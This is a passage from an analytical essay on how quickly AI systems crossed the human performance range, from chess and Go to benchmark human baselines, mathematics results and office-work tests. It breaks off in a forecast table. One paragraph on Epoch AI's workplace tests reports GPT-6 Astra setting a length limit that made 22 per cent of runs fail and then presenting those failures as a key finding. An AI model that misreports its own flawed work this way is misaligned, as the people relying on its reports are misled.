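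The end date of 2006 is also debatable, because IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. But the stronger player can lose a six-game match, and Deep Blue was a supercomputer, while the 2006 rating comes from a Swedish list that tests programs on ordinary PCs.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs entered the human range no later than 1987, relying on informed guesses because early programs did not play in tournaments. It dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. They played only three games, but five months later a new version won 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten Ke. Even if the May version would have won only one game in eight against Ke, the October version was probably stronger than him.

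AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts its timeline with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television in 1956. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM advertised as a former Connecticut champion, though he didn't win that title until four years after the game. The timeline ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Tinsley lost only seven games in his 45-year career, so a draw was about the best result anyone could expect against him.

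StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020) labels the 2018 result superhuman, but the evidence is that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit. How well AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can. The twenty years span two games, since the early programs played the 1998 original and AlphaStar played its sequel.

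Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the back of the eye. Doctors and programs look for it in photographs. Their sensitivity is the percentage of diseased eyes they catch, and their specificity is the percentage of healthy eyes they clear. Adding the two and subtracting 100 gives a rough overall score, which is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfection. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs with the average of 14 ophthalmologists.

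| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, 1996 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 72 |
| A program from 2007 | 86 | 77 | 63 |
| A program from 2013 | 97 | 59 | 56 |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 91 |
| Average ophthalmologist | 82 | 95 | 77 |

Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart. Neither figure reflects steady improvement. Researchers tested the programs on different photographs, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they show no progress until Google's neural network overtook the doctors in one step. The twenty years also cover only a small part of the human range, near the top, because the programs were already just below the experts when the period began.

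The choice of expert matters too. Medical Xpress (2019) reports a study in which Google's algorithm was clearly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but roughly level with retina specialists. Most programs are also worse than the best one. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent and most did no better than human graders.

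AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) describes the shortest crossing. The task is to say which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to, with five guesses allowed. The median score among five untrained people was 81 per cent, and the better of two practised people scored 94.9 per cent. A neural network beat the untrained median in 2012, and another beat the better practised person in 2015.

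Image classifiers took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained adult, then only three more to cross the human range. The first complete chess program already played like a novice, but chess programs then took 49 years to cross the human range. Image classification therefore fits Yudkowsky's view, while chess fits Hofstadter's. However, the top of the human range in image classification was set by one person who had practised on a few hundred images. If people identified dog breeds in photographs for a living, the range would probably be wider and take longer to cross.

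### Novice, amateur or professional

The crossing time depends greatly on where the bottom of the human range is set. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at about 1500 and players of national standard above 2000. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* treats a rating of 2300 as expert level. The table gives the time from each of these levels to Rybka's rating of 2902 in 2006.

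| Bottom | Rating | Best program reached it | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 800 | 1957 | 49 years |
| Average club player | 1500 | Mid-1960s | About 40 years |
| National standard | 2000 | About 1980 | About 26 years |
| Expert | 2300 | About 1989 (interpolated) | About 17 years |

Even after reaching expert level, chess programs took almost two decades to cross the rest of the human range. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year over the whole period and 35 a year from 1980 to 2006, so they did not cross any part of the range especially fast.

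In Go the choice matters much more. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, who held the second professional rank (2 dan), in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. Starting from the professionals, the crossing took five months if it ended with Lee, or nineteen if it ended with Ke Jie. The five-month figure depends partly on when the matches were scheduled. AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0, so it was already well above his level in October, and nobody knows when it passed him.

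### Why chess took half a century

A traditional chess program looks at its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then picks the line that leads to the best position. If each side always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, a million. Every extra move multiplies the work by the same factor. Doubling a computer's speed therefore lets it look only a fixed fraction of a move further ahead, however fast it was to begin with.

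If each extra move of depth adds about the same number of Elo points, so does each doubling of computation. Computers got faster exponentially, with a doubling every 18 to 24 months by the usual rule of thumb, so ratings should have risen in a straight line. The slope gives the value of a doubling:

points per doubling = points per year × years per doubling

A rise from 1300 to 2800 in 40 years averages 37.5 points a year. That is about 56 points per doubling of computation if computation doubled every 18 months, or 75 if it doubled every 24 months.

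Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) checked this relationship directly in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the amount of computation each one used. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, almost exactly the figure above. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 242 points, so a doubling was associated with a gain of about 73 points (242 × log₁₀ 2).

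Other estimates come from experiments. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, describes how the computer scientist Ken Thompson (no relation to the study above) played versions of the program Belle against each other in the 1970s. The versions differed only in how far ahead they looked. Each extra level added about 200 points and needed a computer about six times as fast, which is 2.6 doublings, or about 77 points per doubling. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, suggests one reason why other methods give lower figures. When a program plays a slower copy of itself, both evaluate positions in the same way, so a little extra depth decides more games than it would against a different opponent.

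| Source of the estimate | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle against itself, ratings of 1400 to 2000 | 77 |
| Thompson and colleagues, programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Deep Blue's designers, planning their hardware | 60 |
| Versions of Rybka with more processors | 30 to 60 |
| Swedish rating list, as of 2003 | 35 |

The gain also shrinks as programs improve. Belle gained less from each level once its rating passed 2000. Blass writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that today's best programs gain almost nothing. Faster computers alone therefore cannot explain why the ratings rose in a straight line.

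That cause is better software. Thompson and colleagues find that computation accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings. But software improved over the same decades, so tests on fixed hardware are needed to separate its effect from that of computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that on equal hardware, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes only 30 to 50 per cent of recent progress to computation. The gain of 73 points per doubling therefore includes a good deal of software progress, and with the software of 2016, programs could have reached the top of the human range several years before Deep Blue.

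These figures also let us measure the width of the human range in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computation. The range from an Elo rating of 800 to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 spans 2,082 points, or 8.6 OOMs at 242 points per OOM. The computation that chess programs used grew by 0.14 OOMs a year. At that rate, programs would have taken 61 years to cross the range, somewhat longer than the 49 they actually took. If computation had grown tenfold every year, they would have crossed it in less than nine years.

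Go gives some support to this reading. Thompson and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 246 rating points in Go, nearly the same as in chess. Since 1990, Go programs have roughly doubled their computation every year, an annual increase of 0.3 OOMs and twice the rate in chess. Go ratings rose by 84 points a year, also about twice the rate in chess. The match is looser than it appears, because the Go ratings are converted from ranks and computation accounts for only 49 per cent of their variation.

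Chess masters owe their lead over weaker players to the patterns they recognise, while programs crossed the human range largely by considering more moves. The programs' slow progress therefore shows how little extra search adds to playing strength, not how hard it would have been to improve a program that played chess as people do.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Search worked badly in Go, where each side has many more moves to choose from and it is hard to tell who is ahead. Handicaps in Go are measured in stones, the extra pieces the weaker player may start with on the board, and by the early 2010s the best programs were gaining about one stone a year. Before AlphaGo, the programs Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten players of the highest professional rank only with a head start of four or five stones. If the best of them still needed four in early 2015, they would have drawn level in 2019 at that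 rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about three years ahead of the trend.

AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to judge positions, so it wasted less search on bad moves. DeepMind first trained it on human games and then on games against itself. It also had far better hardware than its rivals. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Individuals, pairs of friends and university groups had written most of the earlier programs. The three years are therefore partly due to a rich company deciding to enter the field. But the new method also helped a great deal by itself, since the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine, as a reader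 of Slate Star Codex pointed out.

DeepMind then stopped training on human games. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days it won by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm. In chess it went from random play to stronger than Stockfish, then the leading program, in four hours.

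The four hours and the 49 years measure different things, although they are sometimes compared directly. The field needed 49 years to find methods and hardware good enough to beat the best human, and AlphaZero needed four hours to learn once DeepMind had both. Those four hours also took a lot of computation, because AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips. One such chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. In nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, which would take a person about 240 lifetimes at ten games a day for fifty years.

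Training time would be the right comparison if developers could simply run an existing method on a new task. AlphaZero came close to this for board games, although programs had already beaten the best humans at all three of its games. StarCraft, where players can't see most of the map and must act in real time, took longer. DeepMind announced in November 2016 that it would work on the game, and AlphaStar beat its first strong professional in December 2018. Two years is still far shorter than the decades chess took, and most of the two years went on research.

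### Beyond the best human

Chess programs kept improving about as fast after they passed the best humans as they had before. AI Impacts reports a top rating of 3558 on the Swedish list in July 2020, 656 points above Rybka's in 2006. That is a gain of 47 points a year, compared with 43 before 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump on the same list between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years, and part of it came from new test computers.

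In July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, was rated 3547, according to Thompson and colleagues. That is 665 points above Carlsen's record. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect about two points from 100 games, the equivalent of four draws. But rating gaps between engines and people are less reliable than gaps between people. Humans and engines each get their ratings from games within their own group, and few games connect the two groups, so the whole engine scale can shift. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that at the start of 2012 all the top engines on one rating list lost about 200 points at once, although the programs were the same. The organisers had presumably changed their method.

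Ratings also stop being informative when nearly every game is a draw. Suppose an engine draws 90 per cent of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 0.55 on average, so the gap between them is

400 × log₁₀(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 35 points

No program could get further ahead of that engine in direct play, however much computation it had. The best engines seem to be approaching this point. Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, gained at most 20 points on its predecessor. A contributor to the forum thread *Doubling of time control* extrapolated that one leading engine would stop benefiting from extra time at a rating of about 3700 to 3800. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* predicts that nothing will ever pass 4000 because of the nature of chess itself. If 4000 is the ceiling, an engine can be rated at most about 1,100 points above Carlsen, which is roughly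 half the gap between a novice and Carlsen.

Draughts requires no extrapolation. Geller reported in *Checkmate for checkers* (2007) that Chinook became unbeatable when its makers solved the game. Mathematicians call the solution "weak" because it shows how either side can force at least a draw from the starting position but does not cover every position that could arise after bad moves.

Go provides a better measure of how far programs have passed humans, because handicap stones can even out a game between the two. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete on even terms, so the organisers gave Shin two stones and extra time to make the chances roughly equal. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo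 also could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game heavily and won the other two.

A lead of two stones is about a twentieth of the human range in Go. A beginner starts at 30 kyu and the best amateurs reach 7 dan, which is 36 ranks higher, and one rank is worth about one stone. Professionals extend the range to nearly 40 stones. The lead looks much larger in Elo points. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero 5135 points and Shin 3800, a gap at which Shin would win about one even game in 2,200.

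The two measures disagree less than they seem to. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points of territory ahead, with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. If a player as strong as KataGo would have that chance, two stones are worth about 800 Elo points at that level, compared with about 200 on the European amateur scale. Strong players make so few mistakes that a small head start nearly always decides the game.

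Territory gives a third measure of the gap. Shin won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo took back about 14 points of his head start in one and 7 in the other. These figures are rough, because a player who is ahead will give up a few points to stay safe. Shin would also need a larger handicap if KataGo could think for as long as he could. The handicap measures the gap only in ordinary strong play, since amateurs have beaten top programs by exploiting specific weaknesses.

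The level of the best human players can also rise as they learn from programs. Karlsson describes how professional Go players began to improve after Leela Zero, a free program, let them see which moves it was evaluating. AI Impacts similarly suspects that Carlsen's record would be lower if he could not have learned from chess programs.

### What is unusual about games

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, said in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that he works on games because their rules are easy. AlphaZero could practise so much in nine hours because it got instant, free feedback, whereas Google's eye program needed doctors to label its photographs. Programs are therefore unlikely to cross the human range within hours of training on tasks that lack such feedback.

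Other features of games could make their crossing times misleadingly long. People keep playing a game for centuries only if they can keep improving at it, so the famous games probably have unusually wide human ranges. A commenter on Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) adds that much of this width comes from training. Suppose that with years of practice almost anyone could become a decent amateur at Go, about ten stones below the best professional. If programs improved by a stone a year, they would cross the gap between untalented and talented trained players in ten years, but would take nearly forty to get from beginner to champion. The first gap is more relevant to forecasting how soon an AI as capable as an ordinary scientist would match Einstein, since both scientists are well trained.

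Grace also considers whether chess programs gained unusually little from faster hardware, by comparing them with brains. Doubling a brain's size would be a change of about 7 SD. Given a correlation of one third between size and intelligence, that predicts a gain of about 2 SD in intelligence. She converts this into 300 Elo points, using a guess from a book on chess talent, whereas doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60. Crossing a range of 2,000 points would take about 7 doublings at 300 points each, but between 33 and 67 at 30 to 60 points each. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any measured brain, and Grace calls each step problematic. But if general AI systems scale even half as well as the estimate suggests brains do, they could cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did on the same hardware trend.

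The hardware trend has also changed. For most of the period AI Impacts recorded, small teams worked on these programs with whatever computers they could get, and the computation used in chess grew by 38 per cent a year. When DeepMind brought far more money and hardware to Go, along with a better method, progress that should have taken about four years took one.

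## How fast general AI systems passed human baselines

Deep Blue could only play chess. Language models released since 2022 take the same exams as chemists, lawyers and programmers, so forecasters can ask when a single system passed people across many tests. To answer that, they need human baselines, which are the scores of specified groups of people on tests that AI also takes, and a way to combine tests that differ greatly in difficulty.

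### Entering people as if they were models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with Google DeepMind on a method called the Rosetta Stone, which compares models tested on different benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and most models have been tested on only some of the dozens in use. The researchers fitted item response curves to all the scores at once, estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses nearly the same method.

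A capability of 2.54 means little by itself, so General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the scale for comparison. The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group in the database as if it were a model.

| Group | Who they are | Capability | Best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
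| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people from other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Teams or majority votes | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | The best individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the strongest model in the database, at 2.81. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of one easy benchmark, so only differences on the scale are meaningful, as with Elo ratings.

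The dates come from a straight line fitted to the three best models at each point in time. The line climbs from 0.55 to 2.54 in 29 months, or 0.82 a year. The gap between average humans and domain experts and the gap between domain experts and top performers are both 1.99, so the forecast adds another 29 months at the same speed. If the human range runs from crowd workers to the best individuals, AI would cross it in just under five years, compared with 49 years for chess.

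### A photograph game and twenty maths problems

The main analysis uses only two to four scores for each human group, and top performers have two. A top player got 90 per cent on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent on MATH, a collection of competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The medallist tried only 20 problems and got two wrong because of arithmetic slips.

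By 2025 the best models were scoring above 95 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, so on that test alone the medallist would rank below GPT-5. Only the photograph score can have put the top performers so far above GPT-5. The lab describes these top performers as elite, such as winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. But its October 2027 forecast is mostly about when models will recognise places as well as a champion does.

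The lab gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028, and says that this leaves out any uncertainty about how capable the top performers are. That uncertainty is large, because near the top of an S-shaped curve a small change in score means a big change in ability. Suppose GeoBench's curve has a slope of 1. If the player had scored 95 per cent instead of 90, the estimated capability would rise by

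ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) − ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.75

At a rate of 0.82 a year, AI would need 11 more months, which moves the date to September 2028. A score of 85 per cent would bring the date forward to March 2027. Both dates are outside the interval.

### When crowd workers outrank experts

The main analysis leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. Most of the eight test common sense or simple pattern-spotting, and some of their designers chose questions because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When the lab included them, the average human was rated more capable than the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

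This happens because the scale measures how difficult a benchmark is for AI. Crowd workers have mostly taken the common-sense tests, so they get a lot of credit for doing well where models did poorly. The generalists' scores come almost entirely from hard science and maths. The lab tried filling in perfect scores for generalists and experts wherever average people had scored over 90 per cent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, who still ranked higher than seems right. The lab thinks this is probably because it has no scores for average people on the hard benchmarks.

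More data would probably put the human groups back in order, but no single scale can represent the fact that different things are difficult for people and for AI. With the eight benchmarks removed, the study supports the narrower claim that by May 2025 the best models answered technical and scientific exam questions more accurately than PhD-level specialists.

The date when AI passed the average human is much less certain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, crowd workers averaged 34.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020, more than two years before the lab's date. On the full set of benchmarks, by contrast, a model would pass the domain experts before it passed the average person.

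### Mathematics, from word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

General AI systems have passed human baselines in mathematics, which is clear even without a fitted scale. In 2021, all AI systems still struggled with word problems for schoolchildren (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computation (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 and reached the gold medal standard, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

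Olympiad problems have known answers that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI's olympiad medals shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean that AI would make important advances in research. In an early 2026 interview, published as Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still used olympiad gold as a baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve.

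The research results arrived within a few months. In August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ten long-standing open problems with about $2,000 of computation in total, according to an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. This took them 88 hours, according to Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 more open problems.

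One of those papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Nobody had ruled out zeros in any full strip on either side of the line until the October paper, which ruled them out in a quarter of the region where they could be. On 20 November, 45 days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the day of the proof.

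These successes are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

AI reached the Navier–Stokes result less than five years after it was working on children's word problems, 26 months after olympiad silver, and 14 months after gold.

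OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, so the result isn't a one-to-one comparison with the best mathematicians. Over 88 hours, that many agents work 880,000 hours, as much as one person working full time for 440 years. People also contributed. Alpöge is himself an expert, and Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The October papers are better evidence of what AI can do cheaply. Leech and colleagues report that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

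OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 in the release, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of all those it tried. That success rate is low, but no mathematician has ever solved 234 open problems in one go. Only 21 per cent of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model did more than disprove other people's conjectures. There is less evidence about whether AI can also match the best mathematicians at deciding which questions to ask. Leech and colleagues call the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis unprecedented in significance, but they quote a reader's verdict of "nothing much" on its originality.

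### A year ahead of the forecast

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's line reaches about 3.8 in November 2026, well short of the 4.53 it assigns to top performers. In mathematics, AI had already passed them, roughly a year ahead of that line. The lab had named FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, as one of its two hardest benchmarks. Its human baseline comes from teams of 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists in total, who had internet access and together solved 35 per cent of their problems in four and a half hours. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

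This is consistent with the forecast, because the line tracks an average over many subjects and mathematics is ahead of the average. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of Epoch AI's index. It scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because, like games, it offers instant feedback.

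The best people are still ahead elsewhere, including at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that takes a long series of decisions to win. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best general models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 per cent, against an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. The models may know the game from their training data, so Epoch AI also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. Top humans led there too, by about 95 per cent to 35.

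### Office work

It is harder to say when AI passes people at a job, because somebody has to judge whether a legal brief or a budget is any good. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and graders compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In 2025, according to Margondai and colleagues, the graders rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the tasks.

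That was further from parity than it seems, because ties count in the model's favour. If graders called a tenth of the comparisons a tie, two equally good workers would each be "as good or better" 55 per cent of the time. But in December 2025 OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2, and a model equal to the experts would score that high only if 42 per cent of the comparisons were ties. So AI probably overtook the experts on GDPval around the end of 2025. The newest models are harder to place, because OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026.

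A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and ends with one finished product. But employees often have to find out what their colleagues want, gather the material themselves and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on this kind of work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks from their own employer, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task without help.

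The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the task requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models did not meet the standard for employees either.

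This test makes it hard to see when AI passes the human baseline. Epoch AI, which now partly automates basic chart-making, removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always be tasks that models fail. The pass mark is also set at the standard of a specialised research organisation, and many office workers would not meet it.

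Other new tests of professional work provide even less information about how people perform. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, and that the fields where advanced AI is most valuable matter more. The 12 per cent score on GDPx doesn't show that AI is below the human range, since a lawyer would presumably fail nearly all the chip design tasks and a chip designer nearly all the legal ones.

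Reliability probably explains much of the delay. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI by how long its tasks would take a person, and found that the length of task that models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe similar growth in programming, where agents could reliably finish some half-hour tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An employer, though, wants much better than even odds. The philosopher Toby Ord showed that METR's data fit a model in which AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. On that model, the tasks that AI completes 99 per cent of the time are shorter than those it completes half the time by a factor of

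ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69

Closing a 69-fold gap takes about six doublings, or three and a half years at seven months per doubling. AI could therefore match people on a kind of task in half of its attempts and still be years away from doing it reliably enough to go unchecked.

Heavy users describe something similar. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He answered "almost", and said that important gaps remained but had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

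### Which people, and under what conditions

The date when AI passed a human baseline depends on the human score as much as on the machine's, and the human scores are often poorly measured. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab accepts that this criticism applies to its own data.

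One of the best-known human baselines, the expert score of 89.8 per cent on MMLU, was an estimate by the test's creators, not the result of experts sitting the exam. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0 per cent. Researchers later found errors in 6.5 per cent of the questions, so the 0.2-point lead was too small to be meaningful.

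Even when experts take the test, the human baseline depends on which experts and which questions are chosen. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. When it came out in late 2023, specialists scored 65 per cent on the full set and the best model scored 39. Most comparisons now use a subset called Diamond, on which specialists scored 81 per cent and highly educated people from other fields scored 22, below the 25 expected from guessing. Both figures are distorted because the makers chose the Diamond questions partly on the basis that specialists had answered them correctly and most outsiders had not. OpenAI later recruited new specialists, who scored 70 per cent on Diamond.

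OpenAI's o1 model passed 70 per cent in September 2024, and its o3 model passed 81 per cent in December, so the choice of experts moved the crossing date by only three months. An error in the baseline shifts the date less when AI is improving quickly. If models had gained one point a year, the same 11-point difference would have moved the date by more than a decade.

The time limit can determine whether AI or human experts score higher. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. The agents got a lot done quickly but benefited less from extra time than the humans did.

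Researchers seldom measure how much incentives affect human scores, but the effect could be large. Suppose careful crowd workers would score 90 per cent on a four-choice test, but one in five clicks at random because they get paid either way. The group then averages 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77 per cent. With a slope of 1, that lowers the group's estimated capability by about one unit. If AI capability grows by 0.82 units a year, AI would appear to pass the average human about 14 months too early.

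Human baselines also depend on which tools people are allowed to use. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 Microsoft study in which an AI system diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 very difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or ask colleagues, as they would have for a baffling patient. The AI's lead over doctors working normally is probably smaller.

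The comparison also depends on whether the baseline is one person or several. On ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of puzzles with coloured grids, an average crowd worker solved 77 per cent, but at least one member of a small panel could solve 98 per cent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent with a limited amount of computation and 88 per cent with much more. The first score was just below the average crowd worker's and the second was well above it, but both were below the panel's. A model's set-up still affects its score two years later. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to the model.

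The top of the human range is much easier to locate in mathematics because famous open problems avoid most of these difficulties. Nobody has to recruit a sample of experts for the Riemann hypothesis, because the best mathematicians had been free to work on it since 1859, with any tools they liked and, from 2000, a million-dollar prize for a solution, and none of them had solved it without AI.

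## Forecasts that count in human standard deviations

Once an AI system has passed every living mathematician or programmer, forecasters have nobody left to compare it with. To predict how far ahead it will be a year later, some of them extend the human distribution upwards. They estimate how many standard deviations (SDs) of human skill AI gains from each tenfold increase in effective compute, guess how many such increases are coming, multiply the two numbers, and add the result to the level that AI has already reached.

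### Six OOMs in one year

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the most explicit calculation of this kind in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025). He starts at the point where AI can do all of an AI company's research, so that removing all but a few of the human researchers would hardly slow it down. His median guess is that better algorithms would then raise effective compute by 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) within a year. At the previous rate of about 1.2 OOMs a year, that gain would have taken about five years.

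A company could use such a gain to run more copies of its AI, run them faster or make them more capable. Greenblatt assumes a mixture in which each OOM triples the number of copies, makes them 1.25 times as fast and adds 1.2 SD of ability. The SD here is the spread of skill among people in one profession, which he treats as a bell curve.

| | At full automation | Six OOMs later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 15 million |
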